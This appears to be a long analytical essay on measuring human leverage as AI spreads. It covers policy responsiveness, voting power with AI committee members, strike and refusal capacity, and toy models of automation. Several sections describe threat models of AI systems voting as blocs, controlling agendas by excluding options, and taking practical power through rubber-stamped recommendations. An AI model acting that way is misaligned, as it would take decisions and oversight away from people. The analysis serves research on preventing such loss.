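If elections still decide what governments do, 50 million people without jobs can vote to tax the machines and live on the revenue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while votes decide less and less. To tell these futures apart, a model needs a measure of what votes achieve. One candidate is responsiveness, the effect of citizens' preferences on policy, which researchers estimate from past decisions. Another is decisiveness, the ability of a person or group to settle a decision, which a modeler can work out from the rules.

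### Whose preferences American policy follows

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, gives the best-known estimate of responsiveness. Gilens had collected survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in United States policy. For 1,779 of these proposals, he and Page estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, their proxy for economic elites. They also recorded which side the main interest groups took and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

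They then estimated the effect of each group's preferences while holding the others constant. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when one in five of the affluent supported it, and 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Interest groups also had a substantial effect. The chance of adoption was about 30 percent whether or not people with median incomes supported the change.

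These results let us measure responsiveness as the change in a policy's chance of adoption per percentage point of support. A 60-point rise in support among the affluent increased the chance of adoption by 27 percentage points, or 0.45 points per point of support. For the median citizen, the figure was close to zero.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same 1,779 proposals. Majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of them, or 89.6 percent. Only the other 185 can show whose majority prevails when the two conflict:

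| | Adopted | Not adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favor, rich opposed | 20 | 58 | 26% |
| Rich in favor, middle opposed | 40 | 67 | 37% |

The rich got their way 98 times (40 + 58) and the middle 87 times, or 53 percent to 47. Branham and colleagues note that this is not statistically distinguishable from an even split, and conclude that the rich are overrepresented, but not by much.

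An even split is the wrong baseline, though, because the government adopted only about a third of these 185 proposals. Whoever opposed a change therefore usually won, and the middle opposed change more often than the rich did. If adoption had nothing to do with who supported what, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. The adoption rates of 37 and 26 percent avoid this problem and suggest that the rich have a moderate advantage, on the border of statistical significance.

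Enns makes a related objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. Even on issues where the middle and the affluent differ in their level of support, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Both groups tend to rank proposals in much the same order, so a government that listens to only one group will mostly satisfy the other.

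Gilens and Page replied that this would be democracy by coincidence, in which average citizens may often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too. That reply is correct for a definition of leverage. Dahl's drivers would have kept to the right without his command, and a citizen whose wishes happen to match the government's plans has no power over it. Congruence, Branham and colleagues' term for how often policy matches a group's preferences, is therefore no substitute for responsiveness.

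But the reply doesn't make the estimate of zero reliable. Across all the proposals, the correlation between the two groups' support is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. When preferences are this similar, a statistical model has little information for separating the two groups' influence, and small errors in measuring opinion can change the estimates a lot. Gilens and Page put the correlation at 0.78 after correcting for errors that the two measures share, but Branham and colleagues question whether the correction removes shared errors or real similarity in opinion.

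A modeler could therefore defend any starting value for the median citizen's leverage over the American government from almost nothing to a little less than the leverage of the affluent. If the lowest value is right, AI could hardly disempower the median citizen, who would already have had almost no leverage by 2002.

### Why responsiveness should be a result of the model

Defining leverage as responsiveness would be circular, even with a precise estimate, because responsiveness is the outcome that leverage should explain. Dahl's measure has the same problem.

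Governments respond to people for reasons such as fear of losing an election or a need for workers and taxes. A modeler can calculate responsiveness from these causes and compare the result with estimates like the ones above. Responsiveness is then an output of the model, so people who disagree about its size are disagreeing about how well the model fits.

Researchers could not detect a sharp drop in responsiveness until years after it happened, because the 22 years of data contain 185 clear disagreements between middle-income and rich citizens, about eight a year. The measure also takes preferences as given. If a government used AI to persuade citizens to want what it was already planning, their preferences would closely match its policies, and a researcher who didn't know the order of events could mistake the match for citizens' influence.

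### Decisive coalitions

Decisiveness avoids the circularity because it depends on the rules and on who has a vote, both of which a modeler can establish before any decision. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A minimal coalition is a decisive one that would stop being decisive if any member left.

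Three proposed metrics track changes in who decides: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems.

A committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for every trio. If two of the seats pass to AI systems that always vote the same way, perhaps because they are copies of one model, the three people can still decide without them, but the AI pair can also decide with any one person. That leaves four minimal coalitions, three of which contain a single human. A decision still takes three votes, but the smallest number of people who must agree to it has dropped from three to one.

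### How often a vote makes the difference

These metrics show which groups can decide, but not how much influence each member's vote has. A modeler can use a voting-power index for that. The one that the lawyer John Banzhaf popularized in 1965 measures how often a member's vote changes the result if every combination of the other votes is equally likely.

For each member of the five-person committee, the other four can vote in 16 ways. The member's vote decides the outcome when those four split two against two, which happens in six of the 16, so each member's chance of being decisive is 0.375.

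After the AI pair arrives, each person votes alongside two other people and the pair. Those two people and the pair can vote in eight ways. The person is decisive in two of them, when the pair votes yes and both other people vote no, or the reverse, so the person's chance of being decisive is 2/8 = 0.25. The pair is decisive whenever the three people disagree, which happens in six of the eight ways they can vote, so its chance is 0.75.

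The normalized Banzhaf index divides each of these chances by their sum. The three people have 0.25 each, which adds up to 0.75, and the AI pair also has 0.75. So people hold 60 percent of the seats but only 50 percent of the voting power. The same calculation gives these results for other committees:

| Committee | People's seats | People's voting power | Each person's chance of being decisive |
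|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 100% | 100% | 0.375 |
| Four people, one AI system | 80% | 80% | 0.375 |
| Three people, two AI systems voting separately | 60% | 60% | 0.375 |
| Three people, two AI systems voting as a bloc | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Two people, three AI systems voting as a bloc | 40% | 0% | 0 |

Real voters have lost all their power this way without AI. In 1964 the six supervisors of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115 to pass. It passed if, and only if, at least two of the three supervisors with the most votes supported it, so the supervisor with 21 votes, 18 percent of the total, could never change a result.

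Whether AI systems vote as a bloc therefore matters as much as how many seats they have. A committee that buys all its AI members from one company should probably expect them to vote together. People can also form a bloc. If the three people in the fourth row do so, they win every vote and the AI pair has no power.

The index's main weakness is its assumption that all combinations of votes are equally likely, which gives an AI bloc that faithfully represents the public the same score as one that opposes it. The index is also not much use for national elections. With a million voters, each has about a 0.0008 chance of being decisive, and automation doesn't change that unless AI systems get the vote. The index works better for boards, courts, agencies and other small bodies that might give seats or decisions to AI.

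### Three ways to lose decisions

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide, as in the committee above. In agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

Disenfranchising some people can raise the index for those who remain. If the committee abolishes two of its five seats instead of giving them to AI, each of the three remaining people's chance of casting the deciding vote rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Averaged over the original five people, the chance falls to 0.3, because the two who lost their seats now have none. A modeler who measures only the remaining members would record this loss as a gain.

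Agenda control doesn't show up in the index at all, since it leaves every vote in place. Suppose the five people choose between plans A, B and C. Two members prefer A to B and B to C. Another two prefer B to C and C to A, and the last prefers C to A and A to B. A majority then prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the committee votes on two plans first and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order determines the result:

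| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |
| A beats B | C beats A | C |

In the second row, C beats A three to two and then loses to B four to one. In all three cases the people cast every vote, but an AI system that only drew up the schedule could pick the winner.

Leaving an option out is simpler still. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people don't know about the options an AI system has excluded. An auditor could estimate its effect by giving a second committee the full list for a sample of decisions and counting how often its choice differs from the first committee's.

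People have never had complete control of the agenda, however, and AI could also give some of it back. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* compares a legislator who uses a trustworthy AI tool under his exclusive control to draft a bill with one who relies on a company's lobbyists. The first may well have more say over the law. A model's baseline should therefore include the influence that lobbyists and officials already have over the agenda.

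### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee reaches this state when a bloc of AI systems takes a third seat. But a five-person committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all five members. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore a poor warning sign unless the modeler also looks at who belongs to them.

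Other work on voting rules helps explain why such a state could last. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) proves that a rule with a single minimal winning coalition is stable, meaning that no group just large enough to change it would agree on a replacement. Gafni (2025) studies groups that can vote to replace their own voting rule. Under one set of assumptions about what members expect, only dictatorship survives every vote, and other rules can lead to dictatorship through a series of replacements. Both results apply equally to human dictators, and neither predicts that AI systems will end up in charge.

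Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover their agency: AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly. Only the first follows from the voting rules. The other two depend on stocks such as trained people and installed machines, so a model of decision rights alone can't show whether a loss is permanent.

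To prevent that outcome, Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. This works better than reserving seats, because reserving 60 percent of the seats for people would still allow the committee in which they have half the voting power. If every decision instead needed three votes, including at least two from people, the AI pair could no longer win with only one person's help. Each person's chance of being decisive would return to 0.375, and people would have 75 percent of the voting power.

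### Legal power and practical power

All these numbers measure legal power, which is the right to make a decision. Practical power also requires someone to carry out the decision. In November 2020, voters in Myanmar gave the governing party a large majority. The army seized power the following February, on the day the new parliament was due to meet, although the number of votes and the rules for counting them had not changed.

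A simple way to include this in a model is

practical power = legal power × probability that the decision takes effect

If a committee member has a 0.25 chance of being decisive and the administration carries out 80 percent of the committee's decisions, the member's practical power is 0.2. The 80 percent should be estimated from decisions that the administration would rather ignore. A government might carry out 95 of every 100 decisions and disregard only the five that threaten it, so an average over all decisions would overstate the committee's power when the two conflict.

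The probability depends on what the government needs from people, including officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that surveillance, automated production and autonomous weapons could make governments less dependent on their populations. If so, votes would lose practical power because the other kinds of leverage had weakened. If a modeler calculates the probability from labor or taxes, adding them separately to practical power would count them twice.

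Practical power can also pass to AI while a person keeps the legal right to decide, as when an official approves whatever an AI system recommends. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI system's authority is. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own, because a fall from 10 percent to 1 percent could mean that officials have stopped checking or that the recommendations have improved. An agency could tell which by inserting some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many its officials reject.

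### Changes in steps

Legal decision rights change in steps, on the dates when a legislature amends a law or an agency delegates a task, and the steps can differ in size. If AI systems that vote as a bloc take three seats, one at a time, on a five-seat committee that decides by majority, the people's share of seats falls by 20 percentage points each time, but their voting power falls from 100 percent to 80, then 50, then 0. Losing the third seat reduces their voting power as much as losing the first two combined.

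A modeler can represent formal decision rights as a stock of seats held by people. Delegation to AI reduces the stock, and laws that return decisions to people increase it. Voting power is an auxiliary variable, which the model recalculates from the seats and the voting rule whenever either changes. A smooth annual rate of decline would be reasonable for the average of a thousand committees that delegate at different times, but not for a single parliament or supreme court, where one amendment can shift all the voting power at once.

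Practical power can change gradually between those dates. If officials check fewer recommendations each year, an agency may have handed over most of its decisions long before a new law gives the AI system any formal authority. The law would then appear in the model as a sudden loss of legal power, although the agency's work would barely change.

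## The capacity to refuse together

The last of the five candidates is people's ability to strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders in large enough numbers to have an effect. Officials and soldiers, for example, can stop a government from carrying out a decision by refusing to act on it. Someone who refuses alone usually just loses their job or goes to prison, so this kind of leverage depends on how many people refuse at the same time and how long they can keep going.

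### What a modeler can count

Much of this ability is a stock of organizing capacity, meaning the accumulated membership, savings and mutual trust that let people refuse together. Membership passes the freeze test and is measured in persons. It grows as people join and shrinks as they leave, retire or lose their jobs.

Savings are also a stock, and a modeler can convert them from dollars into person-days, each of which is one person off work for one day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) uses nearly the same unit, a day of idleness, for each scheduled workday that an employee misses because of a stoppage. Dues add to a union's strike fund, and strikes reduce it. If the fund holds $2 billion and the union pays each striker $100 a day, it can support 20 million person-days.

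A modeler can measure leverage over a state by counting the people in posts the state can't run without, such as tax officials, grid operators and soldiers. Automation can reduce this number without anyone losing their job. If a machine could take over a tax official's work tomorrow, the state no longer depends on that official, even if it keeps paying them.

Mutual trust is a soft variable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources and found that groups cooperate better when they can communicate, monitor one another, punish rule-breakers and settle disputes. A modeler could record which of these a group can do instead of inventing a scale for trust.

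### What a strike threat is worth

Suppose a union has 1,000,000 members, each with enough savings for 20 days without pay. Each day that a member stops work costs the economy 400 dollars of output. The value of the union's threat is

threat = members × days of savings × output lost per person-day

which is 1,000,000 × 20 × 400 = 8 billion dollars. If machines can cover 90 percent of the lost work, each person-day costs the economy only 40 dollars, and the threat falls to 0.8 billion. The union still has the same members and the same savings.

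Leverage is therefore an auxiliary variable, calculated from organizing capacity and indispensability. Organizing capacity is a stock, here 20 million person-days. Indispensability is the withdrawal loss per person-day. A modeler who measured leverage by organizing capacity alone would miss the entire fall in leverage.

The threat would also fall to 0.8 billion dollars if the members' savings shrank from 20 days to two while employers needed their work as much as before. The union could then recover by collecting more dues. After automation, a fund ten times as large would restore the old threat only until machines covered more of the work. A simulation should therefore report capacity and indispensability separately, as well as their product.

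The same calculation works for taxes. If 200,000 self-employed people, who pay their taxes directly rather than through an employer, each refuse to pay 5,000 dollars, the state loses 1 billion dollars.

The formula assumes that every member takes part in a strike and that every day of it costs the same. The daily cost varied in the dockworkers' strike, and participation can be even harder to predict.

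### American unions and strikes

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026), 14.7 million American employees belonged to a union in 2025, down from 17.7 million in 1983. Membership fell by only 17 percent, but union density, the share of employees who are members, halved from 20.1 to 10.0 percent. Even if membership had stayed at 17.7 million, density would have fallen to about 12 percent, because the number of employees rose from about 88 million to 147 million. The number of members limits how many people unions can call out on strike, while density gives a rough idea of how many other workers might replace them.

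Membership is very uneven:

| Group of employees | Union members |
|---|---|
| Local government | 37.8% |
| Protective services, such as police and firefighters | 31.3% |
| Utilities | 17.8% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 13.6% |
| All private employers | 5.9% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3% |
| Finance | 0.8% |

The office industries at the bottom of the table do much of the work that AI may automate early, and they have almost no union members to resist automation. Utilities and transport, where a strike can stop other industries, are more unionized. A single national figure for organizing capacity would hide this difference.

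Data center construction is currently adding union members. Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers* reports that unions represented 84,000 more construction workers than the year before, and data centers accounted for 70 percent of the growth in construction. Those members may leave when the projects end.

Strikes are a flow, and they change much faster than membership. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* shows that the number of workers in major stoppages, which involve at least 1,000 people, rose from 25,300 in 2017 to 485,200 in 2018. The figures include lockouts, in which the employer stops the work, but these are rare.

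Whether strike activity rose or fell can depend on the unit. The number of workers in major stoppages rose from 271,500 in 2024 to 306,800 in 2025. But the days of idleness reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell from about 3.4 million to 1.5 million, because the average worker was out for five days instead of 12. A union whose threat to strike succeeds doesn't have to strike, so neither series measures organizing capacity.

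### Why nearly identical groups act differently

Workers considering a strike usually want to know how many others will join, because a small group of strikers is easy to punish. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) models this by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. He expects untenured teachers, whom a school can dismiss more easily, to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

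Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts first. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 take part. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still acts, but nobody is willing to be second, so only one person takes part. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51.

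Granovetter writes the process as

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the proportion of people acting at step t, and F gives the proportion whose threshold is at or below that level. The process stops when F(r) = r, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been reached is already acting.

He also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds vary, is 12, the equation gives about four participants. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. So a modeler who knew the exact average willingness to strike could still be wrong about whether a strike happens.

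Organizing capacity affects thresholds. In the crowd where only one person acts, suppose a strike fund lowers everyone else's threshold by one. The two people who needed two others to act first now need only one, so they join. The rest then follow in turn, and a small addition to the stock has raised participation from one person to all 100.

A modeler can therefore let membership and savings change gradually while participation jumps. Granovetter doesn't explain where thresholds come from, so the link between savings and thresholds is an extra assumption that needs testing.

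### Preferences that people hide

Thresholds would be hard to measure even if people answered questions about them honestly, and under a repressive government many don't. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly supporting something one privately opposes. Each person who hides their opposition makes the government look more popular, which discourages others from speaking out.

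Kuran (1989) notes that the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 all surprised the world. Neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall, and his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile. Kuran adds in the online magazine Persuasion that Lenin was telling audiences only weeks before the February revolution that he would never see it.

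Researchers can sometimes ask people afterward what they had expected. Using surveys from 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concluded that East Germans who protested before their government fell had overestimated their chance of success. Such surveys come too late to serve as a warning, and people who know how events turned out may misremember what they expected.

These surprises make it hard to measure all of a population's organizing capacity. Union members and savings can be counted, but the number of people who would join those members is mostly hidden. A modeler could treat this hidden willingness as a parameter and run the simulation with several values. Estimating it from the number of protests would be a mistake, since a country can stay quiet for a decade either because people are content or because nobody wants to protest first.

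### Civil resistance since 1900

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled the best-known data on what happens when large numbers of people refuse to cooperate with a government. Their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared violent and nonviolent campaigns. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) updates the data and counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a government or win territorial independence. Of the 565 that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. A campaign counts as a success if its own actions achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

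Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones even after accounting for the type of regime, its military strength and its use of repression. But the comparison is observational, and more people may join a movement when the government already looks weak, which could explain part of the association between size and success.

A more famous claim from this research is that governments don't survive once 3.5 percent of the population mobilizes against them. In a country of 50 million, that is 1.75 million people. Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, wrote for the BBC that nonviolent protests of this size had never failed. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the figure a tendency among past movements, not a law. Bahrain's movement, which began in 2011, appears to have failed decisively even though more than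 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, and most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent.

A model in which a government falls automatically at 3.5 percent participation would be wrong about Bahrain and about most of the successes. It would also treat participation on one day as if it were the stock behind it. Chenoweth thinks organization, momentum and leadership are probably as important as numbers and often come before them. In a passage quoted by the Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, Chenoweth also points out that the crowd is usually much smaller than the public that supports it.

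Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. About 65 percent succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent did from 2010 to 2019. Violent ones did even worse, at 8 percent. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduces a later version of the data, dates the start of the decline to 2001. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 percent of cases since 2010. That isn't directly comparable with Chenoweth's figure, which also covers campaigns for independence and stops at 2019.

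Researchers disagree about the cause. The Peace Science Digest summarizes research suggesting that governments have learned to respond more skillfully. Chenoweth finds more support for changes in the movements. The average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but 1.3 percent after 2010. These explanations are hard to separate, since a government that divides a movement early will also keep it small.

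Most of these campaigns tried to overthrow a government, while gradual disempowerment would more likely resemble the slow erosion of a democracy. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2019, nearly 70 percent of which ended in authoritarian rule. Most of those countries later recovered, especially in the last 30 years. But all of their governments still depended on people to run them, so the recoveries are weak evidence of what would happen under a government that didn't.

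### When soldiers and officials refuse

Large movements often win because people the government relies on stop supporting it. In 2000, Serbian security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners turned against apartheid after Black-led strikes and boycotts, along with international sanctions. During Sudan's 2019 revolution, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the regime. Chenoweth argues that larger movements are more likely to cause such defections.

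Automation can weaken this effect without reducing the size of the movement. Suppose a government needs the work of 50,000 police officers and soldiers to control its capital, and it has 60,000. It loses control if more than 10,000 refuse, or more than one in six. Now suppose machines replace 40,000 of them one for one. The government still loses control if more than 10,000 people refuse, but that is now more than half of the 20,000 it employs. Once machines can do the work of 50,000, it can keep control even if everyone it still employs refuses.

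The number of officers who must refuse didn't change between the first two cases, but the fraction tripled. A modeler who tracks only the number would miss how much harder it has become to organize the refusal. The government may also find it easier to select the smaller force for loyalty.

Machines create new posts. If 500 technicians keep the police drones working, the government depends on those 500 until other machines can replace them. They might coordinate more easily than 10,000 soldiers, but the government can also afford to pay them more and watch them more closely.

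Kulveit and colleagues argue that past systems relied on people, so even the most abusive ones eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The capital in this example shows how that limit could disappear. The state only has to automate enough of its enforcement that the remaining officers can't stop it.

### A model in which society's strength accumulates

A modeler who wants society's power to be a stock has a precedent in political economy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, describe a contest between an elite that controls the state and the rest of society. The state's capacity is its ability to enforce decisions and raise taxes. Society's capacity is its ability to organize and act collectively, for example through protests or strikes. Both run from 0 to 1 and change according to the same equations:

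x(t) = x(t − Δ) + iₓΔ − δΔ

s(t) = s(t − Δ) + iₛΔ − δΔ

Here x is society's capacity, s is the state's, Δ is the length of a step, i is the rate of investment and δ is the rate of depreciation. Each equation is the bathtub equation, with investment as the inflow and depreciation as the outflow.

The two sides then fight over the economy's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if its capacity is at least as large as society's plus a random amount that represents luck. Investing in a little more capacity therefore helps either side most when the two are nearly equal, and helps little when one is far ahead.

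Capacity is also harder to build from a low level. When capacity is below a threshold, γ, the cost of each unit of investment rises by the size of the gap. This extra cost could represent the effort of setting up a union's first branches and finding its first organizers.

With suitable numbers, the model can be worked out by hand. Suppose a unit of capacity adds 1 − |x − s| to a side's chance of winning, and an extra unit of investment costs 0.4 + 5i. Investment continues until the gain equals the cost, so above the threshold

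i = (0.6 − |x − s|) ÷ 5

or zero if that is negative. Below the threshold, the distance to it comes off the number in brackets. With γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.04 a year, three starting points give very different results:

| Society and state at the start | Society's first-year rate of change | State's first-year rate of change | Society and state in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 1 and 1 |
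| 0.2 and 0.7 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 and 0.4 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.4 and 0 |

Acemoglu and Robinson call these outcomes inclusive, despotic and weak states, and illustrate them with the histories of Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. The despotic state ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one because it has no strong opponent to compete with. The results are similar when both sides plan ahead instead of considering only the present.

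The effect of a shock depends on its size. Suppose the state and society each start with a capacity of 0.5, and automated policing suddenly raises the state's to 0.85. Both capacities continue to grow, and society eventually catches up. If policing raises the state's capacity to 0.95 instead, both shrink, and society's falls to zero. These values depend on the invented numbers, but Acemoglu and Robinson also find that the same kind of shock can strengthen both sides in one country and lead to despotism in another.

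Their model includes an inflow, which Sahoo's equation for decision-making capacity lacks, so society can recover. But capacity still has no unit, and the model leaves out whether the elite needs people, so a societal capacity of 0.5 has the same effect whether people or machines run the power stations.

A modeler could fix this by multiplying society's capacity by its indispensability before the contest. If both sides start at 0.5 and machines can cover 90 percent of people's work, society's capacity counts as only 0.05. Each unit society builds also adds only a tenth as much to its chance of winning, which is too little to justify the effort, so society stops investing and its capacity starts to fall by 0.04 a year. In this version, people lose leverage immediately, and their organizations decline afterward because there is less reason to maintain them.

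### Surveillance, infiltration and recovery

Repression can drain organizing capacity directly. Governments arrest organizers, seize funds and make membership dangerous. Chenoweth describes authorities who infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence before they have built broad support. In a model, arrests and resignations are outflows of members, and distrust among those who remain raises their thresholds.

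Surveillance could weaken collective refusal much more than the number of arrests suggests. In Granovetter's first crowd, all 100 people take part because one person is willing to start. If the police arrest that person beforehand, none of the other 99 people take part. Automated analysis of people's messages and movements might make such people easier to find. AI could also help a state influence what its citizens believe, which Kulveit and colleagues think might make coordination harder.

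A modeler should represent automated policing's two effects separately. Surveillance reduces the stock of people who can organize, while police robots reduce the government's need for officers who might refuse orders. Banning surveillance would slow the first effect but wouldn't make the government depend on human officers again.

Refusing together can also build the capacity to refuse again. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood found that defiance during El Salvador's civil war motivated further collective action, which is a reinforcing loop. A long strike could therefore empty a union's fund while bringing in new members.

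Unions can also use their leverage to protect it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* reports that some have already won limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement. When automation puts members at risk, they use the threat of a strike to slow it down. This is one of the balancing loops that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual disempowerment argument. The loop is strongest while employers still need those members. A union that waits until machines can do 90 percent of the work would be bargaining with a threat of 0.8 billion dollars instead of 8 billion.

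## What each definition does to the same model

A union that slows automation also protects the work that gives it leverage. How much this helps depends on what leverage consists of. A small model can show the difference if only the formula for leverage changes.

The model follows the automated share, A, which is the fraction of income that automated rather than human work earns:

dA/dt = g × A × (1 − A) × (1 − p × L)

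The left side is the change in A per year. On the right, g × A × (1 − A) makes automation spread slowly at first, when few firms have experience with it, and again at the end, when few tasks are left. With g = 0.4 per year and no resistance, the automated share rises by 3.6 percentage points a year when A is 0.1 and by 10 points when A is 0.5. L is human leverage on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last factor represents people using it to slow automation. With p = 0.5, full leverage (L = 1) halves the speed of automation.

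The values of g and p are invented, so only the comparison between definitions matters, not the number of years. For simplicity, the model assumes that people want to slow automation, though many would welcome a good deal of it. It also simplifies by treating A as a stock, although a share of income is a ratio of two flows. A larger model would calculate A from stocks such as installed machines and trained people.

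### Five formulas for leverage

- **Labor:** L = 1 − A. Leverage is the share of income that people earn by working.
- **Spending:** L = 1 − 0.5A. Households receive half of automated income, for example as dividends, and spend everything they receive.
- **Tax:** L = 3(1 − A) ÷ (3 − 2A). The state taxes wages at 30 percent and automated income at 10 percent, and leverage is the share of revenue that comes from wages. If A is 0.5, then out of 100 units of income the state collects 15 from wages and 5 from automated income, so L is 0.75.
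- **Votes:** L = 1. Automation doesn't take away anyone's vote.
- **Refusal:** L = C × (1 − A). Organizing capacity, C, starts at 0.9 and moves toward 1 − A, because people gradually stop maintaining organizations whose members employers no longer need.

The last formula needs a rule for how quickly C moves. Stange (1999), in *Generic Structures*, a teaching paper from MIT, describes the usual one:

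dC/dt = (1 − A − C) ÷ delay

Each period, the stock closes part of the gap to its goal, and it closes more when the gap is larger. With a five-year delay and a fixed goal, it closes about 63 percent of the gap in the first five years. Stange uses this rule for beliefs, such as those of a lemonade seller who takes about an hour to accept that demand has really changed, so applying it to unions is an extra assumption.

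The table shows how long automation takes to grow from a tenth of income to nine-tenths:

| Definition | L at A = 0.1 | L at A = 0.5 | L at A = 0.9 | Years from 0.1 to 0.5 | Years from 0.5 to 0.9 | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| Refusal, no delay | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 13.4 |
| Refusal, five-year delay | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
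| Refusal, C never falls | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 14.5 |
| Labor | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 15.1 |
| Tax | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 17.3 |
| Spending | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 17.8 |
| Votes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 |

### Why the years differ

The two halves of the transition take equally long if the model has no leverage. The same is true if leverage is defined as votes, because votes act as a constant brake that automation can't weaken. Under every other definition, the second half is faster because automation reduces leverage, which weakens the brake and speeds up automation further. A modeler can detect this reinforcing loop by comparing the two halves, even without knowing the formula.

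Part of the difference in total years comes from where leverage starts. If labor leverage stayed at its initial 0.90, the transition would take 20.0 years, so the loop removes 4.9 of them. It removes 3.9 years under the tax definition and 3.2 under the spending definition. The loop is weakest under the spending definition because households keep half of automated income, so L can never fall below 0.5.

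The refusal definition gives the fastest transition of the five because automation reduces leverage both by making people easier to replace and by weakening their organizations. A longer delay before those organizations weaken slows automation a little, since the unions outlast some of the work they were organized around.

Whether the tax or the spending definition gives the longer transition depends on p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 reverses their order, and the transition then takes 39.7 years with tax and 39.4 with spending. Tax leverage is slightly higher early on, because automated income is taxed at a low rate and so adds little revenue, but it falls much further later. Strong leverage prolongs the early part of the transition most, which is when the tax definition gives the higher value.

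The transition under votes is also long in large part because every definition uses the same p. This assumes that a full set of votes slows automation as much as complete control over the supply of labor, and nothing supports that. Someone who thinks elections have little effect could give votes a p of 0.1. Automation would then take 12.2 years, less time than under any of the other four definitions.

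### Disempowerment spirals

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes loops in which a threat undermines the capacity to respond to it. In the paper's first example, organized crime slowly takes over a city. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes the next step of the takeover easier.

The essay, also published on Substack as *Disempowerment spirals*, distinguishes three abilities: noticing a problem and working out a response, carrying out the response, and coordinating with others. In the small model, organizing capacity represents coordination, while labor, spending and taxes roughly represent the means to carry out a response. Nothing represents the first ability, so the people in the model always notice what is happening. If they increasingly relied on AI systems to tell them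 how automation was going, the model's results might be too optimistic even for slow transitions.

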